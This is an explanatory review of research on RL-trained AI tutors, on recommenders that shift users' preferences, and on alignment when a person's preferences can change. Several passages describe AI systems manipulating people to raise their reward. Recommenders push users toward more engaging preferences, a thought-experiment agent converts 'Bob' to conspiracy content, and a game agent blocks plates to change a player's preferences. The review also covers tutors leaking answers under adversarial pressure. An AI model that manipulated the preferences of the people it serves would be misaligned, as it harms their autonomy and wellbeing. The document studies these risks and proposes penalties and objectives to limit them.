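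The students in both projects cooperate with their tutors. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) found that tutors often gave answers away when simulated students pressed for them, although simple safeguards made this less common.

### What Eduardo learned to do

The table compares how tutors performed with the simulated student on 494 new problems. The last column shows how often, in recorded maths conversations, a scoring model scored the tutor's next message higher than a human teacher's. TutorRL-7B is the tutor from the 2025 project, and the number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.

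| Tutor | Average gain | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eduardo-27B | 0.29 | 9% | 89% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Eduardo-27B before training) | 0.22 | 9% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.24 | 7% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% | 75% |
| Eduardo-4B | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.13 | 83% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (TutorRL-7B before training) | 0.14 | 93% | 60% |

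Training raised the largest model's gain but did not make it give away fewer solutions. Macina and colleagues consider simulated gain a weak way to rank tutors, because all the competent ones score between 0.19 and 0.29. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which nearly always gave away the solution, scored 0.14. How often a tutor gives away solutions also depends heavily on the test. In the 2025 project, Qwen2.5-7B did so in only 29% of conversations. One likely reason is that the newer judge also penalizes tutors for naming the method too early.

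The clearest change was in how Eduardo taught. In a separate set of simulated conversations, explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9% of the largest model's teaching moves. Requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9% to 21.8%, although they are not part of the reward. These requests suit the test well because they get the student to write out reasoning that it can reread later.

Eduardo also stopped asking students to work independently. Human tutors withdraw support as a student improves, which helps over many problems. Eduardo's horizon is one conversation about one problem, so withdrawing support brings no reward before the test. A longer horizon, with several problems and a test at the end, might restore this behaviour.

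Good instructions can achieve some of the same effects without RL. On a 0-to-1 scale for how well tutors support a student's own reasoning, Eduardo-27B scored 0.96 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.83. When the instructions included the scoring criteria, both scored 0.98, and Claude scored 0.92 on pressing students for rigour, compared with Eduardo's 0.67.

### Coaching tutors with real students

Macina and colleagues did not test Eduardo on people. The closest evidence comes from tutors that designers instructed to coach but did not train on learning gains. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving tutor had no detectable effect on students' exam performance.

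In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor made for a physics course. Each of 194 Harvard undergraduates took one lesson with the tutor and one in a class built around active problem solving, in random order. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. The class was a demanding comparison because experienced teachers had refined it over many years.

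However, the students took their tests straight after the lessons. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, point out that a later test without the tutor might have revealed a deficit. Kestin and colleagues recommend AI tutors mainly for introducing new material. They hope this will free class time for group work and harder problems, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

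Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found a much smaller effect in a much longer trial, which followed students in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, during daily remedial maths sessions. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, withholds answers and asks guiding questions. The other grades continued with their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

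Students in the chosen grades improved by an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on the district's maths test. Human tutoring programmes average about 0.3. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes 0.14, the implied effect of a full year of participation. That figure adjusts for students who left the remedial programme, and it is too high if they kept some of the benefit after leaving.

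The AI may have contributed little even to this modest gain. Earlier estimates of the gain from Khan Academy practice without Khanmigo are about as large, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two because students received both together. Students also rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, use did not detectably change. Khan told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the trial showed "how much motivation matters".

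Requiring students to use a tutor may not be enough either. In a one-class experiment in the same district, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after making a mistake. AI help improved their answers to the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

### When questions stop helping

Students who do talk to a tutor can still get stuck. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, studied 1,260 sessions in which university chemistry students planned solutions with a tutor that would not solve problems for them. They counted a student as stuck after a wrong, vague or hesitant answer, or a request for help. After the first such message, 39.7% of students gave a fully correct answer in their next one, compared with 18.8% once they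 had been stuck for six or more messages.

A question from the tutor's script was associated with a 20-percentage-point higher chance of recovery when the student first got stuck, but only a 3-point higher chance by the fourth message. Over the same period, the increase associated with addressing the student's error rose from 5 points to 12. After a scripted question failed, students recovered 28.1% of the time when the tutor asked another, compared with 39.8% when the tutor addressed the error instead. A fifth of the sessions ended early, and in these the tutor often kept asking for concepts the student could not supply.

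These are associations, and students who stay stuck for six messages may have more serious difficulties. Recovery is also defined as a correct next answer, which is not the same as learning. But the pattern suggests a risk in any rule that only forbids giving the answer. When Ahtisham and colleagues replayed 150 of these moments to a model instructed to guide students without giving the answer, it responded with a question every time.

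### From simulated students to real ones

Eduardo also relies heavily on questions. After training, 63% of its moves were guiding questions or requests for justification. Eduardo's handover gate allows more help, including naming the method, once the student has made an attempt. But its training does little to teach it to recognize when a student is about to give up. The simulated student is told that a test is coming and that it should collaborate with the teacher. It replies to every message and can't leave, whereas the Tennessee students could ignore their tutor and mostly did.

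The test also makes learning easier for the simulated student than it is for people, because the student can still see its own messages when it attempts the new problem and doesn't have to remember anything. For a person, this would be like taking an open-notes exam right after the lesson. A tutor could score well by getting students to write good notes, even if they wouldn't understand those notes a week later.

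Macina and colleagues answer part of this objection by evaluating Eduardo with a different simulated student and on conversations recorded with human teachers. Its teaching scored well there too, so it had not merely learned the quirks of one model. But those evaluations use other models to judge the teaching and don't measure what anyone learned. A direct test would randomly assign students to Eduardo or to the model it was trained from, then examine them weeks later without help from either.

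### What a test score leaves out

Even an accurate measure of learning would cover only part of a tutor's effect on a student. Liu and colleagues measured how readily people gave up once their assistant was gone. Eduardo's reward doesn't include a similar measure, so a tutor gets the same reward whether a student has learned to ask the next guiding question themselves or now waits for the tutor to ask it. A tutor could also put a student off maths and still receive full reward if the student's score rose. The reward doesn't count encouragement either, which made up 1.7% of the largest model's moves before training and 2% afterwards.

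Richardson and colleagues add abilities that an exam with set questions can't measure, such as noticing that a problem has no single answer or deciding which problems are worth working on. They know of no randomized trial that has followed such abilities over the years it takes to develop them.

The reward also assumes that the student wants to learn the method. Eduardo's instructions are to keep deepening the student's understanding even if the student can already solve the problem. A tutor that refuses to give the answer doesn't let the student choose whether to learn the method.

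Richardson and colleagues describe a trial with 704 learners which left that choice open. Participants who received feedback on how they had been using their AI assistant asked it for answers less often and later did better without it. Rewarding participants for using less help did not change either outcome.

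## A recommender penalized for shifting its users' preferences

Macina and colleagues rewarded their tutor for changing its partner. Micah Carroll, who warned about the cooking agent's blocking tactic, had earlier worked on nearly the opposite idea for recommenders. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how designers could estimate a new recommender's effect on its users' preferences before releasing it, and then train it to avoid changes they have no reason to trust.

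The recommender shows each user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Designers usually score recommenders on engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. This score doesn't measure how someone came to like what they click on, so a system could replace a person's preferences entirely and still score well. Some preferences also bring in more engagement than others, perhaps because the platform has more content to match them, so a recommender trained by RL over a long horizon has the influence incentive that Krueger and colleagues described. Other researchers would prevent it from planning such shifts, for example by shortening its horizon, but a recommender with a short horizon can still cause them by accident.

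### Inferring preferences from choices

Platforms record which items they show and which ones users choose, but they can't observe users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item as a list of the same length, $x_t$. The user's engagement with an item is $u_t^\top x_t$, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In an invented example, the first number stands for cooking and the second for sport. A cooking fan with preferences (1,0) has an engagement of 1 with a cooking video, (1,0), and 0 with a sports video, (0,1).

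To infer preferences from choices, the researchers assume a rule for how people choose:

$$P(x \mid s, u) \propto P(s = x)\, e^{\beta x^\top u}$$

Here $P(s=x)$ is the share of the slate that consists of item $x$, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they like. With $\beta = 1$, the cooking fan picks cooking 73% of the time from an evenly split slate, but only 23% of the time from a slate that is nine-tenths sport. The rule accounts for what the slate contains, so someone with a feed full of sport doesn't automatically count as a sports fan.

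A transformer uses the user's past slates and choices to estimate how likely each possible set of preferences is at the next step. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until its predictions match the recorded choices. Tian and colleagues inferred their operators' beliefs in much the same way, and both methods depend on the assumed link between what people think or want and what they do.

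### Simulating users under a new recommender

The trained network can serve as a simulated user. The new recommender produces a slate, the network estimates the user's preferences and picks an item, and the program adds the slate and the chosen item to the user's history. By repeating this for many steps and simulated users, designers can see how preferences would probably develop without exposing real users to the new recommender.

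But this simulation starts with people whom the old recommender has already influenced. If the old recommender had pushed someone to an extreme, a new one that kept them there would seem to cause no shift. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network estimates how those preferences would have developed if the user had used a different recommender from the start. No record shows the same person's history with both recommenders, so this network learns by using the estimated initial preferences to reconstruct what users actually did.

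### Two baselines and a distance

Carroll and colleagues choose a few ways a user's preferences could safely change, which they call safe shifts, and use them as baselines. They treat large departures from these baselines as a reason to investigate, without trying to define which shifts are harmful.

The first baseline is the user's initial preferences, $u_0$. Using it treats any change as suspect, and the researchers call it "very crude" because people's preferences change anyway. The second is what they call natural preference shifts, ideally meaning how someone's preferences would develop if they knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Since nobody can do that, the researchers use the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that shows random slates.

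They measure the distance from a baseline as

$$D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the recommender's policy and $x_t^{\pi}$ is the item the user picks under it. Both terms score the same item, first by the preferences the user has developed with this recommender and then by the baseline preferences. Suppose the cooking fan comes to value (0,1) and picks a sports video, (0,1). The engagement is 1 by the new preferences and 0 by the old ones, so this step adds 1 to the distance.

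This measure can miss a shift because it depends on which items the user picks. If the new sports fan picks a video that combines cooking and sport, (0.7, 0.7), the video scores 0.7 under both the old and new preferences, so the distance is 0 even though the user's preferences have reversed. If they pick a cooking video, the distance is −1. The measure is therefore closer to an estimate of how much engagement the recommender gains from the shift than to an ordinary distance.

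### Adding the baselines to the reward

The penalized recommender maximizes its engagement minus the two distances:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u_t^{\pi})\right] - \nu_1 D(u^{\pi}, u_0) - \nu_2 D(u^{\pi}, u^{\text{rnd}})$$

Here $\hat r_t$ is engagement, $u^{\text{rnd}}$ stands for the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalties. Since each distance includes the ordinary engagement term, the objective simplifies to

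$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^\top \left(u_t^{\pi} + \nu_1' u_0 + \nu_2' u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right)\right]$$

The three terms in the inner brackets score each item the user picks by their current, initial and natural preferences. Collecting terms gives $\nu_1' = \nu_1/(1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2)$, and likewise for $\nu_2'$, as long as the two penalties add up to less than 1. Carroll and colleagues gave all three terms equal weight, which corresponds to setting both penalties to one third. (Their pseudocode adds the distance instead of subtracting it. This is probably a misprint, since it would reward the recommender for causing shifts.)

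Suppose the user in the example would still have preferred cooking after random recommendations. The recommender scores 3 per choice, 1 from each term, when it shows cooking videos to a user who still prefers cooking. It scores only 1 if it turns them into a sports fan and shows them sport. Converting the user would be worthwhile only if it led to a lot of extra engagement.

### Simulated users with two attractors

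Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they could check their estimates only if they knew the true preferences. They placed preferences and items around a circle and defined engagement as the cosine of the angle between a user's preference and an item. Engagement was therefore 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users' preferences started near 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

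Two regions of the circle, around 80° and 270°, attracted users' preferences. The value of $\beta$ peaked at 1 in the first region and 4 in the second, so users near 270° much more consistently picked what they liked. By the choice rule, a user shown an even mix of content produces average engagement of about 0.45 per choice near 80° and 0.86 near 270°. The recommender therefore gets more engagement by moving users towards 270°, even though 80° is closer to where they started.

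The users' preferences changed according to a rule adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Users expected future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they drifted towards preferences that those expected slates would satisfy. The researchers chose this set-up so that an RL recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The simulation therefore tests whether their method can detect and limit such shifts, but does not measure how often real recommenders cause them.

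They generated 10,000 user histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 to train the user model. They trained recommenders with either a long horizon ($\gamma = 0.99$) or a short one ($\gamma = 0$), each with and without the penalty. The table gives the average total reward per user for recommenders trained on the true simulated users. The middle columns show how the same choices score under the users' initial and natural preferences.

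| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement and drove users' preferences into one small region. The items users picked had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The value was even lower when judged by natural preferences, because users who saw random slates tended to drift the other way, towards 80°. The short-horizon recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less strongly.

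The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduced its engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The higher sum is unsurprising, since the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it. The paper's plots are better evidence, because they show users' preferences staying closer to both baselines.

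With the penalty, the items users picked suited their initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28), a distance of −0.93 from the first baseline. The recommender was serving preferences that users no longer fully held. A penalty meant to discourage a recommender from changing users' preferences can also reward it for ignoring changes that happen anyway.

### Results with a learned user model

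A real platform wouldn't know how its users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model and tested them on the simulated users themselves. The penalty worked nearly as well as before. It raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52, and this time it lowered engagement by only about 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48.

The learned model was worse at measuring how much harm a recommender did. It put the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. Most of the error came from the natural baseline, where it estimated a score of 1.48 instead of the true −1.83. The estimates still ranked both penalized recommenders far above both unpenalized ones, but reversed the order of the two penalized recommenders. A designer could use such estimates to choose between two very different recommenders, but they are too inaccurate for setting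 a limit on how far preferences may shift.

The training data also made the task easier than it would be in practice. In half the histories, users saw an evenly mixed slate, as the random recommender would show, 80% of the time. In the other half, a program picked a type of slate at random. The slates never depended on what users had chosen before. Most real recommenders do respond to users' choices, so when someone watches a lot of sport, it is hard to tell whether they already liked it or the feed led them to it. Even with this data, the method was somewhat less accurate at estimating how particular users would have developed under random recommendations than at its other tasks.

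### When the choice rule is wrong

The method needs a choice rule because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Suppose someone picks cooking over sport 73% of the time from an evenly split slate. They may value cooking 1 point more than sport and choose with $\beta = 1$, or value it only half a point more and choose with $\beta = 2$. The choices alone can't distinguish these cases. If the person becomes more decisive over time but their preference stays the same, an analyst who assumes a fixed $\beta$ will conclude that the preference has grown stronger.

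Carroll and colleagues tested this by giving their method the wrong values of $\beta$ around the circle. Its estimates of users' preferences stayed close to the best possible ones but got worse as the errors in $\beta$ grew. The wrong values also worsened its predictions of what users picked, so a platform could detect some mistakes without observing anyone's preferences. That check fails when two rules predict the same choices, as in the cooking example. The test also kept the form of the rule and changed only its numbers.

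Real people may not follow a rule of this form. In a study described in CloudResearch's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, participants changed their behaviour to influence later recommendations. For example, someone might skip a video they would enjoy to avoid a week of similar ones, and under the choice rule, this would count as a sign of dislike. Real users can also close the app, whereas the simulated users had to pick something from every slate. Carroll and colleagues suggest solving this by adding an option to choose nothing.

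Asking people how much they liked something doesn't easily solve these problems, because a recommender can influence their answers. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), among the first papers to show this, reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people rated television programmes straight after watching them. Their ratings shifted towards the ones the recommender had predicted for them, roughly in proportion to how far the researchers had raised or lowered the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just responding to a number.

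In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review these experiments and several later ones. Raising or lowering the predicted rating by one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. In experiments where people named their own price for songs, an extra star raised what they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the predictions, and none eliminated the bias.

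However, lists of recommended items had no detectable effect on people's ratings when the lists didn't show predicted scores. The effect of showing scores therefore may not extend to a video feed that just plays the next clip. Adomavicius and colleagues also point out that little research has tested whether the effect lasts even a day. The experiments show that a recommender can change what people report and what they will pay, but they are weaker evidence that it changes what people later like.

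### Random recommendations as a picture of nature

A random feed influences people too. If 70% of a platform's videos were about gaming, a user's "natural" preferences would be the ones they'd have after watching a feed that was 70% gaming. The mix of videos also partly reflects the platform's existing recommender, since people make more of what it promotes. And without a recommender, most people would find videos through friends or by searching, not at random.

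An experiment on the social network X shows why turning a recommender off for some users can fail to give designers a baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm shifted views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

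Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from them. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had avoided the algorithm may have been easier to influence. But the study shows that removing a recommender doesn't necessarily undo its effects on people.

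A recommender can also influence people through other users. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. Carroll and colleagues try to avoid such problems by estimating each user's initial preferences, but their method doesn't model users' influence on one another.

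*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a similar limit on how far, and how quickly, a system may move someone's preferences away from a baseline. It leaves designers to decide which baseline people ought to stay close to, because the right one depends on the person's culture and stage of development. A random sample of everything on a video platform would be a strange baseline for a child, for instance. When preferences can't be observed directly, designers may compare what people would choose in one fixed situation where everyone has the same options, so that differences in what their feeds offered don't distort the comparison.

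### Discovering a preference or acquiring one

The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender and comes to love it moves away from their initial preferences, and probably from what random recommendations would have led them to like. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They call their list of safe shifts incomplete and expect the penalty to discourage some harmless recommenders. They also combine several measures, partly to avoid a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. Strengthening the penalty to prevent harmful shifts will also prevent more discoveries like this one.

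It can also be hard to tell whether the person's preferences have changed at all. The jazz fan may have liked jazz all along but never had the chance to find out. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) develops a theory in which people learn their own preferences from experience, and what they learn depends on how varied that experience is. Someone who only sees cooking videos presented by celebrities can't tell whether they like the cooking or the celebrities. When their feed changes, their choices may change too, although they are only learning about preferences they already had.

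Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a case like this on a large short-video platform. To discourage late-night viewing, the platform promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it showed more of these clips to a randomly chosen group of users. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign.

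Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little data to correct the mistake. The campaign provided that data, and the recommender then kept showing those users related videos. To rule out simple persuasion or novelty as explanations, the researchers tracked how feeds changed after the campaign and compared users who had previously seen different amounts of celebrity content.

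A model like Carroll and colleagues' could misclassify this discovery as a preference shift, because recorded interest in celebrities would be low before the campaign and much higher afterwards. But the campaign may also have created some of the interest, and it is hard to separate the two using only a record of what people watched. Even if people already had the preference, satisfying it may have made them lose sleep. Using initial preferences as the baseline protects whatever people liked at the start, whether or not they would want to keep liking it.

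### Testing the penalty on real users

No published study appears to have tested this penalty on a live recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) describes the general difficulty. Experiments on real platforms are more realistic than simulations, but they tend to be short and depend on what the platforms allow. Simulations avoid those limits but rely on assumptions about how people behave.

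Platforms can already do some of what a live test would need. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, in place of a random selection of other titles. The experiment was a check on the paper's model of how recommendations affect viewing. Similar random variation would help a platform separate what its users like from what it happens to show them.

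The closest thing to a live test is a trial of feeds designed to reduce political hostility. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The 9,386 participants saw either their usual feeds or one of the alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or curiosity, and another added news from a range of reliable sources.

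Taken together, the alternative feeds reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. This change is small but notable, because earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect on polarization. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect on hostility if platforms adopted such feeds themselves, partly because the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

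The designers of these feeds chose how they hoped people would change. Carroll and colleagues' penalty instead discourages the recommender from gaining engagement by shifting users' preferences away from a baseline in any direction. If people would have become more hostile with random recommendations, the natural baseline would include that hostility.

A similar extension could test the penalty without a platform's cooperation. Researchers could randomly assign people to a penalized or an unpenalized version of the same recommender for several months. They could then have everyone choose from the same set of items without a recommender, and again some weeks later. If the two groups chose differently, the recommender had probably changed their preferences as well as their feeds. The researchers would still need to ask people which changes they welcomed.

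## Whose preferences an assistant should serve when it can change them

People can come to welcome a change that they would have refused beforehand, so whether they approve depends on when someone asks them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot satisfy both her earlier preference and her current one.

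The choice is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. Its training may have rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied, with habits that would once have horrified her. The recommender penalty was meant to limit such changes by comparing users' preferences with an estimated baseline. Carroll and colleagues set aside the problem of estimation by assuming that designers know exactly how a person's preferences would respond to every action. They ask which of those preferences the assistant should serve.

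### A model in which the person's standards can change

The standard mathematical description of an RL problem is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible situations, the agent's actions, the chance that each action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that never changes. But people's preferences drift constantly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) acknowledges. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, as

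$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of situations outside the person, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. $\Theta$ is the set of evaluating states the person can be in, where a state $\theta$ includes everything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. $R_\theta(s, a, s')$ is the score they would give in state $\theta$ to an action $a$ that leads from situation $s$ to $s'$. $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next situation and evaluating state, given the current ones and the agent's action. Since $\theta_{t+1}$ depends on $a_t$, the agent's actions help determine the standards by which the person will later judge it.

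A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. If a single policy is optimal with respect to every state the person could reach, designers can use that policy. If none is, Carroll and colleagues call the DR-MDP normatively ambiguous. More data about the person won't remove the ambiguity, because the disagreement is between standards the person would actually hold at different times.

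Designers could treat $\theta$ as part of the situation and write one reward function that depends on it. They would still have to decide whether to value a step by what the person thinks of it at the time, thought at the start or will think later.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues illustrate normative ambiguity with Bob, who scores an agent's actions differently in each of two states. In his natural state, he gives +10 to each step in which the agent does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy content. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives +100 to each step with the content and −100 to each step without it. He returns to his natural state if the agent stops showing it. Never showing the content is the best policy by natural Bob's standards, and always showing it is the best by the conspiracy theorist's.

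One way to combine these standards is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure costs 100 and each later one earns 100, so constant exposure over $H$ steps earns

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100(H-2)$$

Doing nothing earns $10H$ over $H$ steps. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and exposure earns 0. Exposure earns more over three steps, 100 to 30, and over ten steps, 800 to 100. An agent trained on real-time reward therefore converts Bob whenever its horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by RL on engagement come closest to this objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

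Defending the result on the grounds that converted Bob is happy assumes that a point from natural Bob and a point from converted Bob measure the same thing and can be added. Carroll and colleagues give another example, in which maximising the total goes against what the person wants in both states. In the original state, the person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In the changed state, they give 25 and 20. Leaving them alone for ten steps earns only 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because the changed person scores both options higher.

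One could also object that a penalty of −100 is too small. If conversion were really so bad for Bob, he would give the first exposure a penalty that grew with the number of steps he would spend converted. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, natural Bob could raise the penalty again, and the model has no rule for when they should stop.

### Locking in a starting point

Scoring every step by the preferences Bob has at the start removes this particular problem. If he starts in his natural state, each exposure lowers the score by 100 no matter how much he later enjoys it, so the agent leaves him alone.

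But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the designers measure his preferences. The same rule would then have the agent show him conspiracy content indefinitely. If he returned to his natural state and no longer wanted it, the agent would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Measuring his preferences again might not help, because the agent has kept him in a state where he asks for more. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a related risk, "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want over a long period of use, so that it appears only to be serving them.

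Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead an agent to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and rates each further step −10. An assistant that counts only his original ambition keeps encouraging him.

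Carroll and colleagues also imagine a version of the cooking game in which the human player has preferences about the work. The player's liking for onion duty, $\theta$, runs from 0 to 1, and their liking for delivering soup is $1-\theta$. Each onion they place in a pot moves $\theta$ halfway towards 1, and each delivery moves it halfway towards 0. A soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so someone who loves onion duty can get 2 more points of enjoyment per soup than someone who loves deliveries.

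An agent trained on real-time reward could therefore block the plates until a player who loves deliveries gives up and starts carrying onions, and gradually comes to like it. An agent trained on the player's initial preferences would instead try to stop them from ever placing an onion, even when that would help the team, because a single onion moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.5. These are thought experiments, and nobody trained an agent on them, but they show that Hong and colleagues' blocking tactic could be used either to change a player's preferences or to preserve them.

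Lock-in could also affect whole groups. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulates populations in which each person has an assistant with a model of their values, while their environment drifts and sometimes changes suddenly. Strong alignment to fixed values slowed people's adaptation, and a more adaptive approach reduced this slowdown. Values need to change in the simulated world, so the results offer little guidance on someone like natural Bob, whose original values seem worth keeping.

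### Eight notions of alignment

Real-time reward and initial reward are two of eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. Most have the agent maximize the expected sum of $R_\theta$ over all $H$ steps, but they differ in which of the person's states, $\theta$, they use to evaluate each step. Real-time reward uses the current state, $\theta_t$, initial reward uses the first, $\theta_0$, and final reward uses the last, $\theta_H$.

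| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Influence it can reward | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes that lead to higher scores later | Converts Bob if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Producing someone who approves of what happened | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Keeping them as they were, or changing them to achieve their original goal | Locks in a bad start and makes Derek unhappy |
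| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the agent | Any change that those preferences favour | Pushes Derek into poetry and ignores improvements on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, as long as their preferences follow their natural course | None | Rules out welcome changes and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Influence that pays immediately | Favours clickbait and can't plan ahead |
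| Privileged reward | One evaluating state, chosen by the designers | Whatever that state favours, even if it moves the person away from that state | Depends on choosing the right state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | Changes that every state rates at least as highly as inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

If Bob starts in his natural state, the assistant converts him only if it optimizes real-time or final reward, or if the designers privilege converted Bob's standards. An assistant optimizing initial, natural-shifts or myopic reward pushes Derek into poetry, while one optimizing real-time reward leaves him alone because that objective counts his later unhappiness. An objective that works in one example can therefore fail in another. Natural-shifts reward is the closest of these objectives to the natural baseline in the recommender penalty, so Derek's case is a problem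 for that penalty too.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious way to allow some influence. Its name combines Pareto efficiency with unambiguous desirability. If $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ when $R_\theta$ scores every step, the policy is unambiguously desirable when

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

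where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Pareto efficiency then requires that no other policy meeting this condition be better by one state's standards without being worse by another's.

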